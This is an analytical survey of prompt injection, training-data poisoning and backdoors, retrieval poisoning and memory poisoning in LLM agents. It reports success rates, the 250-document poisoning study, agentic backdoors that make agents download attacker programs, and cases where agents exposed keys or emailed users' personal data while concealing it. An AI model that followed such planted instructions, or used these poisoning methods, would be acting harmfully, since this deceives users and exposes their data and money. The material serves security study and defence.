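| Model | AgentDojo tasks | With policy | AgentDyn tasks | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The models differ widely. Reflection AI acknowledges that Beam isn't the best of them, which makes the comparison more credible. But the attack was the same fixed message every time, much like the known attacks in NIST's test. The zeros show that these models resist one kind of impersonation, but it's still unknown how they would respond if an attacker read the policy and wrote something new.

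Even for this one attack, a model that scores zero may have a failure rate above zero. Reflection ran 949 attacks per model on the AgentDojo tasks. If the attacks were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have roughly a 6% chance of resisting all of them.

A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent is bad at completing tasks, including the attacker's. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra gave in to only 1.2% of attacks on the AgentDojo tasks. But on the AgentDyn tasks it completed just 22% of its users' requests when it wasn't under attack, and Reflection warns that the model's low rates are partly due to a failure to act at all.

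### One attempt and many

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and better than even odds after 139 attempts. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, eight attempts would be enough for even odds, and 100 would make success almost certain. An attacker can easily send 100 emails, so even a rate as low as 0.5% may be a significant risk.

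The formula shows why small rates matter, but real attempts aren't independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. Suppose an agent's average rate is 0.5% because 5% of attempts succeed on one task in ten and none succeed on the other nine. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker would have succeeded on about 10% of the tasks, not the 39% the formula gives, because most of the successes would be repeats on the same weak tasks.

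In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 main scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which counted successes automatically, repeating an attack also raised the success rate by less than it would have if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card, reports that when the agent operated a screen with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would have reached 79% by the eighth, but the breach rate was 78.6% by the 200th, and 57.1%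 with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In NIST's 2025 test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have made success nearly certain.

Attempts are also related because success depends heavily on the wording. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same models, they worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. New attempts on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had worked about 1% of the time or less. An attacker may therefore gain very little by repeating a text that failed, but can reuse one that works on the same victim or on thousands of others, and the losses from such an attack would tend to come all at once.

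Attackers also learn over time. For several of the weaker models in the competition, successes began to come faster after somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective method and were reusing it. Outside a competition, defenders can learn as well, since a worker who gets 100 strange emails from a hotel may report them, and a developer who notices an attack can retrain the model or block the sender.

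The 39% figure is therefore probably too high for a single well-protected task, but it may be much too low for a patient attacker who can search many agents for the weakest. For this reason, some developers now report both how often a single injection works and how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Reflection AI had Gray Swan attack Beam with an automated system called Shade, which made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Individual injections rarely worked, but according to Reflection AI, a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. The result for persistent search matters more to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account.

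### Instructions already on the web

All of these tests assume an attacker. To find out how many attackers there are, Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject. About half of the matches were real injections.

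Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about one affected page in every 124,000. The affected pages belonged to only 285 hosts. The team then found more examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. These extra examples help show what injections look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are because the team found them by searching for injection phrases.

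Much of the injected text is copied. The team sorted the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of the injections. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined collection, which suggests a shared configuration rather than separate decisions to add it.

The people responsible were mostly not intruders. In Common Crawl, 81% of the injections were in content from the site's own operator, and another 18% were in material such as job advertisements that a contributor had posted. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users. Their aims varied, and one injection could have several:

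- The largest group, with 8,894 injections, tried to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense.
- Another 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors, for instance by getting a bot to identify itself in a form.
- There were 1,521 that tried to improve somebody's reputation, by promoting a product, demanding a citation or asking for a good review. Among these, 48 promoted a job applicant.
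- Only 13, on ten hosts, tried to extract secrets or an AI system's hidden instructions.

Many of these resemble the site owner's note in the previous section. If an agent obeys one of them instead of its user, that is still an injection, though one unlikely to lead to theft or fraud.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. Just over half were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. An agent that receives only the page's text would never read those. The rest were mostly in places such as comments in the page's code or text hidden by the page's styling.

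Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether these injections work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with four versions of each page. In 5,200 runs, the models followed the injected instruction 81 times (1.6%). On plain text, the rate was 3.9% overall and 8% for small models. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, perhaps because the structure shows that the text was hidden.

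Some of that fall is misleading because the versions with the most code were also the longest, and up to a quarter of the runs on them ended in an error when the page didn't fit in the model's context window. These runs count as failed attacks, even though the model hadn't resisted the injection. In six runs, a model pointed out the hostile instruction and followed it anyway.

The models had no tools in this experiment, so it measured only whether they could be distracted from writing a summary, not whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment. The texts were also crude compared with those in Gray Swan's competition, where people revised their attacks for weeks with money at stake. The web in October 2025 contained many instructions to AI systems, but few seem to have been written with much care.

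The survey's eight pages per million is a minimum. A search for known phrases will miss injections that are disguised, in other languages or in ordinary wording. A dishonest site could also show the hostile version of a page only to AI agents, in which case Common Crawl would have saved the harmless version. The search method may also exaggerate how blunt injections are. Khodayari and Acharya found that 99% openly tried to replace the model's task, but many of the phrases they searched for were instructions of that kind.

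More importantly for the expenses assistant, the survey covers the public web but not private email, documents or workplace chat. The EchoLeak attack came by email, and the attacker needed only the victim's address. An agent's exposure depends on who wants to target its user, which a survey of public web pages doesn't measure.

### From planted text to proven losses

Google has searched Common Crawl for injections too. It found mostly pranks and promotion, but also some malicious instructions, which it reported rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and Acharya note that Google published no estimate of how common injections were overall. The 32% rise could therefore mean a handful of new pages or a great many. It also covers only three months, and part of it might come from changes in which pages the archive saved.

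The security company Palo Alto Networks, whose report Khodayari and Acharya also discuss, found some injections that were disguised and others that changed dynamically. A search for fixed phrases is likely to miss both types, and someone put effort into making them. Later reports of payment fraud and criminal tools also suggest that some attackers are more serious than the pranksters. But finding a page that tries to make an agent send money doesn't show that any agent has done so.

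There is much less evidence of losses than of planted text. Khodayari and Acharya don't connect any of the 15,387 injections in their study to a person or company that lost money or data, though the study wasn't designed to do so. Microsoft said it knew of no attacker who had used EchoLeak.

This could mean that few losses have occurred, and the survey partly supports this. Only 13 of the injections tried to steal information, and most of the rest would at worst have spoiled a summary. Criminals may also have found ordinary fraud against people easier and more profitable than defrauding agents.

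But losses of this kind are hard to confirm, because an investigator has to find the hostile text and it may not last. When Khodayari and Acharya revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in the visible part of the page's code had disappeared since October. The agent's answer may not reveal the attack either. In thousands of cases in the Gray Swan competition, an agent did something harmful and gave its user an answer with no sign of it. If the expenses assistant paid a hotel bill into the wrong account, the employer might record an ordinary case of invoice fraud and never check what the assistant had read.

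## Poisoned training data

In training-data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Because this happens before the model is released, even a thorough check of what an agent has read would not reveal it. The behaviour may appear all the time, such as a preference for one make of car, or it may be a backdoor, which is activated by a trigger such as a phrase, a language or the name of a place.

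Backdoors can come from poisoned data, but a company that supplies a model can also train one in directly, and NIST's request listed intentional backdoors separately. M3AAWG's *Comment on Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, which the anti-abuse industry group sent to NIST, calls data poisoning "The Quiet Threat" because it is hard to detect and its effects may not surface until much later.

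### How a planted example changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to calculate how probable each possible next token is. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts text taken mostly from the web, one batch at a time. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

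where θ is the old weights, θ′ the new ones, L a measure of how badly the model predicted the batch, ∇L the direction in which L rises fastest, and η a small step size. Each step makes the text in the batch slightly more probable, whoever wrote it. If a document contains a trigger followed by the attacker's chosen output, the step makes that output a little more probable after that trigger. More documents with the same pairing push the weights the same way.

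The effect can stay hidden because the trigger rarely occurs in ordinary text. Training on clean documents therefore does little to weaken the association, and the model handles those documents much as it would have otherwise. A developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a test.

Deleting the source page after training doesn't remove its influence from the model, because that influence is mixed into weights that millions of other documents also adjusted. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that repair may require retraining the model from scratch.

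### How poisoning differs from injection

If a hostile email misleads the expenses assistant, the attack happens while the assistant is working, and the attacker's text is in its context window. The victim is the worker who received the email, and perhaps the employer. Deleting the email and starting a new session should end the problem, unless the assistant has saved a note about the email.

A poisoned model already has the fault when the employer starts using it. The fault is in the weights, so every customer of that model has it, although only those whose work includes the trigger will see it. If another company runs the model, the employer can't repair the weights, but it can switch to a different model or wait for the developer to retrain this one.

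Some attacks combine data poisoning with indirect prompt injection. If a rare phrase triggers the backdoor, the attacker has to get that phrase in front of the agent, perhaps by email. The email needn't contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions wouldn't flag it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classifies attacks by the part of the system they affect and when they take effect, and argues that a control on one part can't detect an attack on another. That claim is too strong if it covers an attack's consequences, since software that checks commands before they run could block a harmful one whatever caused it. But it is a good reason not to rely on an email filter to catch a backdoor.

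### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The simplest attack survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. But large models are trained on so much data that an attacker would need a great deal of text to poison even a small percentage of it, which suggested that large models might be safer.

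In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models saw much more clean text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each version three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

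The target behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without any post-training. They compared the perplexity of each model's output on 300 passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not reliably backdoor any model.

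The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For a model with *N* parameters, trained on 20*N* tokens, their share of the data was

420,000 / 20*N* = 21,000 / *N*

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They were enough to backdoor both models, although the larger one trained on nearly 22 times as much text. If success had depended on reaching the 0.0035% share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to backdoor the largest model. At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used, it would have taken about 155,000. A developer can't dilute the poison by adding clean data in proportion to the model's size, and a bigger collection gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

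Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work found harder to plant. The main experiments also stopped before post-training, and in a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

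### Getting into the training data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer, and Anthropic thinks this difficulty has always limited attackers more than the number of documents they need.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could poison public training datasets. Some datasets were lists of web addresses, and the content at an address could change after somebody listed it and before a developer downloaded it. The team estimated that in 2023 it could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. Other datasets were periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. If a snapshot captured a malicious edit, the edit would stay in the saved copy even if moderators reversed it on the site minutes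 later. After the team notified the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted checks that downloaded content matched the original.

Graf and colleagues asked whether comments on ordinary websites could reach a training set. They simulated this by inserting comments into saved pages, without posting on real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed. Getting 250 documents into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is within reach of automated commenting. The estimated success rate depends on one developer's published filters, however, and may be too high because it ignores websites' defences against bots. Text placed in online adverts mostly failed to reach the data.

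### Backdoors that make an agent act

A backdoor can make an agent run an attacker's commands, not just produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the first experiment in which poisoned pretraining data had this effect. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

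One of Hu and colleagues' triggers was a type of file path likely to appear on a particular company's computers. The attacker wouldn't need to send the victim anything, because an ordinary request could contain the trigger. They gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the largest model, 51.9% with the mid-sized one and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was instead a rare string in text attached to the request, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

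As with repeated injection attempts, many tries can turn a low rate per try into a high overall rate. If the tries were independent, an agent that issued the command on 8% of them would reach about 93% on this measure.

Normal tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones, and on requests without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned documents that worked best were ordinary prose, which is harder to filter out than imitation chat transcripts.

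The main result used around half a million short poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish study. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, in a single training run, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish in much larger models. This suggests that causing a harmful action takes more poison than causing gibberish, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much more.

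Attackers can also poison the fine-tuning data that teaches an agent to use its tools. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), 2,500 examples per trigger taught an agent to look up what it had stored about its user and send it out in what looked like a search query. The agent still answered the user's question, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. Developers also collect records of agents at work in bulk to train new agents. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that tampering with a tiny fraction of these records can plant a backdoor while improving the agent's scores, which evaluators may take as evidence that the training went well.

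### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Post-training barely affected the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model. Its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the agent received rewards for completing practice tasks.

Other backdoors have been less durable. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents built on models that a dishonest supplier had backdoored. The agents initially uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker in all 100 tests that included the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut this to 20 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 7 for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed the figures, leaving them at 20 and 8. The backdoor also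 reduced the larger model's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer comparing it with the original would notice.

Graf and colleagues planted a preference between two brands that needed no trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted preference shifted choices by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and by less than 3 afterwards. Fine-tuning removed proportionally more of the effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger ones. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning gives a model much practice at answering questions but almost none at responding to a trigger that doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data.

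A backdoor can remain in a model even when its success rate is close to zero. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Clean preference training reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. But when they also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor returned, even where neither set of poisoned data had worked alone. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two datasets that together produce a working backdoor.

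Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They trained a second, known backdoor into each agent and then trained the agent to ignore it, hoping that the original would disappear too. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and training the agents to ignore it removed nearly all the rest. However, in one agent that was behaving normally again, the team still found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity. They tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so it is too early to conclude that the method works generally.

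### Sites written for AI systems to read

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set, and none of the later studies described here confirms that an outsider has poisoned a deployed frontier model. A well-made backdoor would be hard to find, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. The closest thing to a known attempt is a propaganda campaign.

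In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model. The network's main aim was apparently to flood AI training data rather than reach human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming. TildeOpen's developers excluded the network's sites from their training data.

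Reports disagree about how much the network has achieved. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Lawfare treats the network as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found much less cause for concern. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots several times in April 2025, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited one of the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

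The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, chatbots cited the network almost only when asked very specific questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered. They attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot finds little except propaganda. They acknowledge that their study was small, and 13 questions are too few to establish how often the problem occurs in normal use.

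Riddle, a site that publishes commentary on Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, because propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce. This seems right, since a data void explains why a false article reaches a chatbot's answer, but somebody may have written the article to fill that void. The disagreement is mainly about how often users ask questions on topics with little reliable information.

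Neither figure measures training-data poisoning alone. The four chatbots in the smaller study could search the web, so a false claim might have come from a page they had just read rather than from their weights. An attacker who plants documents for a system to fetch doesn't need to influence its training.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence about training. The researchers found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Because this is only a correlation, they also looked for Chinese state media in open training datasets, ran pretraining experiments and tested commercial models. They wrote in Good Authority that none of these studies could prove the claim alone, but that together they make a compelling case. The effect may have been unintended, since governments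 controlled the press long before language models were trained on it.

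## Poisoned documents, memories and tool descriptions

After training, a model still depends on text that other people can change. An agent may search a collection of documents, reread notes from earlier sessions, and use descriptions of its tools. Corrupting any of these doesn't change the model's weights, so retraining wouldn't help. Switching to another company's model might not help either, because the new model would read the same text. The damage is usually easier to repair than a backdoor, though, since someone who finds the bad text can delete it.

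### How a planted document changes an answer

Many systems answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context window. The collection might be a company's internal wiki, a copy of Wikipedia or the live web. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile documents in the collection.

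The search often works by comparing meanings. A small model called an encoder converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and the software returns the *k* passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. A planted passage therefore has to rank high enough for the search to return it, and then it has to persuade the model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the first study of this attack, expressed these requirements as two conditions. For a question *Q*, a planted passage *P* and the attacker's chosen answer *R*:

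*P* ∈ *E*(*Q*) (retrieval condition)

*M*(*Q*, *P*) = *R* (generation condition)

where *E*(*Q*) is the set of *k* passages that the search returns, and *M*(*Q*, *P*) is the model's answer when *P* is the only passage it has. A passage can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, it may closely match the question but give the model no reason to change its answer.

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. On a standard set of factual questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, even though the simulated attacker had no access to the encoder or the language model. Korn (2026) notes in *Architecture Matters* that the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted passages could be the only ones the model read. When they were, the model had no evidence against the false answer except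 what it had learned in training.

Korn planted one passage per question and had the search return ten passages. The tests compared several systems on 921 questions that the search could normally answer, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini generating all the answers. A system that searched once and then answered gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously got right. An agent that could search again and open individual documents did so on 43.8%, and a system that wrote programs to sort through about 2,600 passages per question did so on 24.4%. Without an attack, all three were right about 92% of the time.

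The agent probably did better because it could look for corroboration, though it still gave the false answer to more than 40% of questions. The third system may have done better because it reasoned better about the conflict, or because the false passage had less influence among 2,600 others. Korn's design can't separate these explanations. A fourth system, in which ten copies of the model debated, each with one document, failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when none of the documents were poisoned.

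Korn also tested ordinary false passages, which were not written to make the search find them. In the simple system, the search returned these for only about 61.5% of questions. When it returned one, the system gave the false answer 52.1% of the time. The optimised passages, which the search almost always returned, also included text meant to discredit the accurate sources, and this text accounted for most of their advantage over ordinary passages in three of the four systems. An outdated policy document that nobody planted could do some of the same damage as an ordinary false passage.

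An attack's success also depends on the model. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an attack that needed two planted documents to appear together succeeded 46.7% of the time against GPT-5.3 and 93.3% against Meta's Llama 4. However, all the reported success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each model may have been tested only a small number of times.

A falling attack success rate can be misleading. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without defences. The defences stopped some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in other cases where it hadn't appeared without them.

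### Web pages that anyone can edit

An attacker who can't get into a private collection may still be able to edit a public web page, though it is harder to predict whether an agent will find that page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and then write a report with citations. They asked three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where the public supplies the content. For most subjects, some pages turned up repeatedly however the question was worded.

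The team simulated an attack by intercepting search results, so that no false text reached the real web. For each agent and subject, they added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search summary of one frequently retrieved page. The two conditions from *PoisonedRAG* then become two probabilities:

P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention | page returned)

For an agent called STORM, the search returned the page in 76.2% of runs, and 48.6% of the resulting reports mentioned the invented name, so the name appeared in 37% of runs overall. The overall rates for the other two agents were 31% and 22%. The main obstacle for an attacker was often getting the page into the search results, and on some subjects it almost never appeared.

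All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, so agents using a stronger model might be harder to mislead. The team didn't attack commercial products, because that would have meant publishing false information, but they did check which sources those products cite. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. This suggests the two products may differ considerably in their exposure to such attacks, although a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

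After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements told the team that they had already seen similar attempts and had changed how they moderate. The team then simulated an attack using 460 questions based on posts in such communities. In 10% of the reports, the agent named a compound that doesn't exist.

### Companies that want an assistant to remember them

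In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an agent to save false or hostile notes that it will read in later sessions. Marketers were among the first to attempt this at scale. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember a company favourably. The companies included a seller of security products and others in fields such as health, finance and law.

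The prompts were behind buttons and links that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received this as a message from its user. Judged by who wrote it, it was an indirect injection, because the company had written the request and the visitor probably hadn't read it.

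Microsoft found that all the companies were real businesses and that free software was available for making such buttons. It counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The report gives hypothetical examples of serious harm, such as an assistant that recommends putting a company's reserves into cryptocurrency, but it documents no victim. A saved preference for one supplier would be hard to notice, since the assistant's advice might still sound reasonable.

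### What agents do with poisoned notes

Coding agents often keep their memory in plain text files, which hold the user's preferences, project rules and lessons from earlier work. The agent's software loads some of these files at the start of every session, and the agent opens others when they seem relevant. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a file contains a hostile rule. The tests used a workspace created for a fictional software engineer and covered Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models each.

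The University of Washington team planted three rules, each in a different file. One required new programs to include code that exposed the engineer's private login key. Another told the agent to install an old software package with known security flaws, and the third told it to recommend a particular credit card. The team then gave the agent an ordinary task that mentioned none of this, and counted how often it followed the rule:

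| Model | Expose the key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, always refused the plainly malicious request to expose the key. They usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.5 also recommended the card every time, perhaps because the rule resembled a genuine preference. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package only because it accepted the instruction but left the user to carry it out. In one case, it copied the instruction into a file that loads in every session.

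Each percentage comes from only ten trials, so small differences in the table mean little. When the team repeated Haiku's key test as the first stage of a longer experiment, the rate was 60% instead of 80%.

In the longer experiment, each agent did a relevant task, then an unrelated one, then another relevant one. Opus followed the planted rules in 26.7% of the relevant tasks, but the rules were still in its files at the end of 96.7% of the sequences. When Opus noticed the credit card rule, it usually ignored it, warned the user and asked whether to delete it. That is reasonable with somebody else's files, but if the user doesn't reply and later switches to a cheaper model, that model will read the same rule. The OpenAI models more often deleted the rule about the key and wrote a safety rule in its place. This removed the danger, but an agent that freely edits its own instructions could also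 delete a legitimate one.

A poisoned note can spread into an agent's work. Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first tasks and in all later ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the rate rose because Haiku found the code it had written in the first session and became less suspicious of the rule. Deleting the note after that session would have left the code in place.

### Getting a hostile note into memory

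Gadgil and colleagues themselves added the rules to the files, after finding it difficult to make the agents do so by showing them outside content. If this were difficult with all agents, memory poisoning would mostly threaten people who copy files from strangers or whose computers an attacker has already broken into.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) found that a single email could be enough to make an assistant leak personal information later. Das and colleagues built a simulated assistant that could read and send email and remember earlier sessions. The attacker could only email the user. When the assistant read the attacker's email, a hostile instruction entered its memory. The instruction did nothing until the user discussed their finances, health, taxes, legal affairs or identity documents. It was then meant to make the assistant email the attacker what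 the user had said. Das and colleagues counted the attack as successful only if the assistant's email contained all the personal information in the user's message.

They tested four ways of giving the assistant a memory. These are the success rates after 100 harmless sessions, without any defence of the memory:

| Form of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list that the assistant edits | 85% | 15% | 5% |
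| Facts that another model extracts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| A searchable store of conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent conversations kept in full | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The GPT-5 figures come from reusing emails designed for GPT-5-mini, so attacks tailored to GPT-5 would probably succeed more often. With Gemini, which Google released in February 2026, the success rate did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions grew, but it did depend on the order of those sessions. In 20 further runs with recent conversations kept in full, 14 reached 100% and the others were much lower.

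These rates apply to a capable attacker. In Das and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, tools and type of memory, and an automated system revised each email for up to 40 rounds. They argue that a real attacker could get similar knowledge by building a copy of a public product. That seems plausible for popular assistants but less so for a company's private assistant.

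The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Claude Code and Codex had to decide to edit files that they seemed to treat as especially trustworthy. In three of the four email set-ups, software automatically saved material from each session, so the attacker didn't have to persuade the assistant to write anything. GPT-5-mini was much harder to attack when it had to edit a list itself, which fits this explanation. But Gemini was not much harder to attack under the same condition, so the model and the effort put into the attack must matter too.

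For the attack to work, the hostile text has to enter memory, return to the context window at the right time and cause the assistant to send an email. A defence can block the attack at any of these steps. For example, saving nothing from sessions in which the assistant had read email cut the success rate to 5% or less, but the assistant then couldn't remember useful information from the user's email.

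Researchers have also demonstrated lasting memory attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini themselves. Das and colleagues describe these as mostly proofs of concept that developers soon fixed. Larger tests are now appearing. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), first published in July, contains 1,227 hand-checked cases covering four types of attack and three routes into memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026), from November, separately records whether an agent encounters a hostile instruction, keeps it and later acts on it. A single success rate would not distinguish an agent that deletes such an instruction from one that leaves it for the next model, as Opus does.

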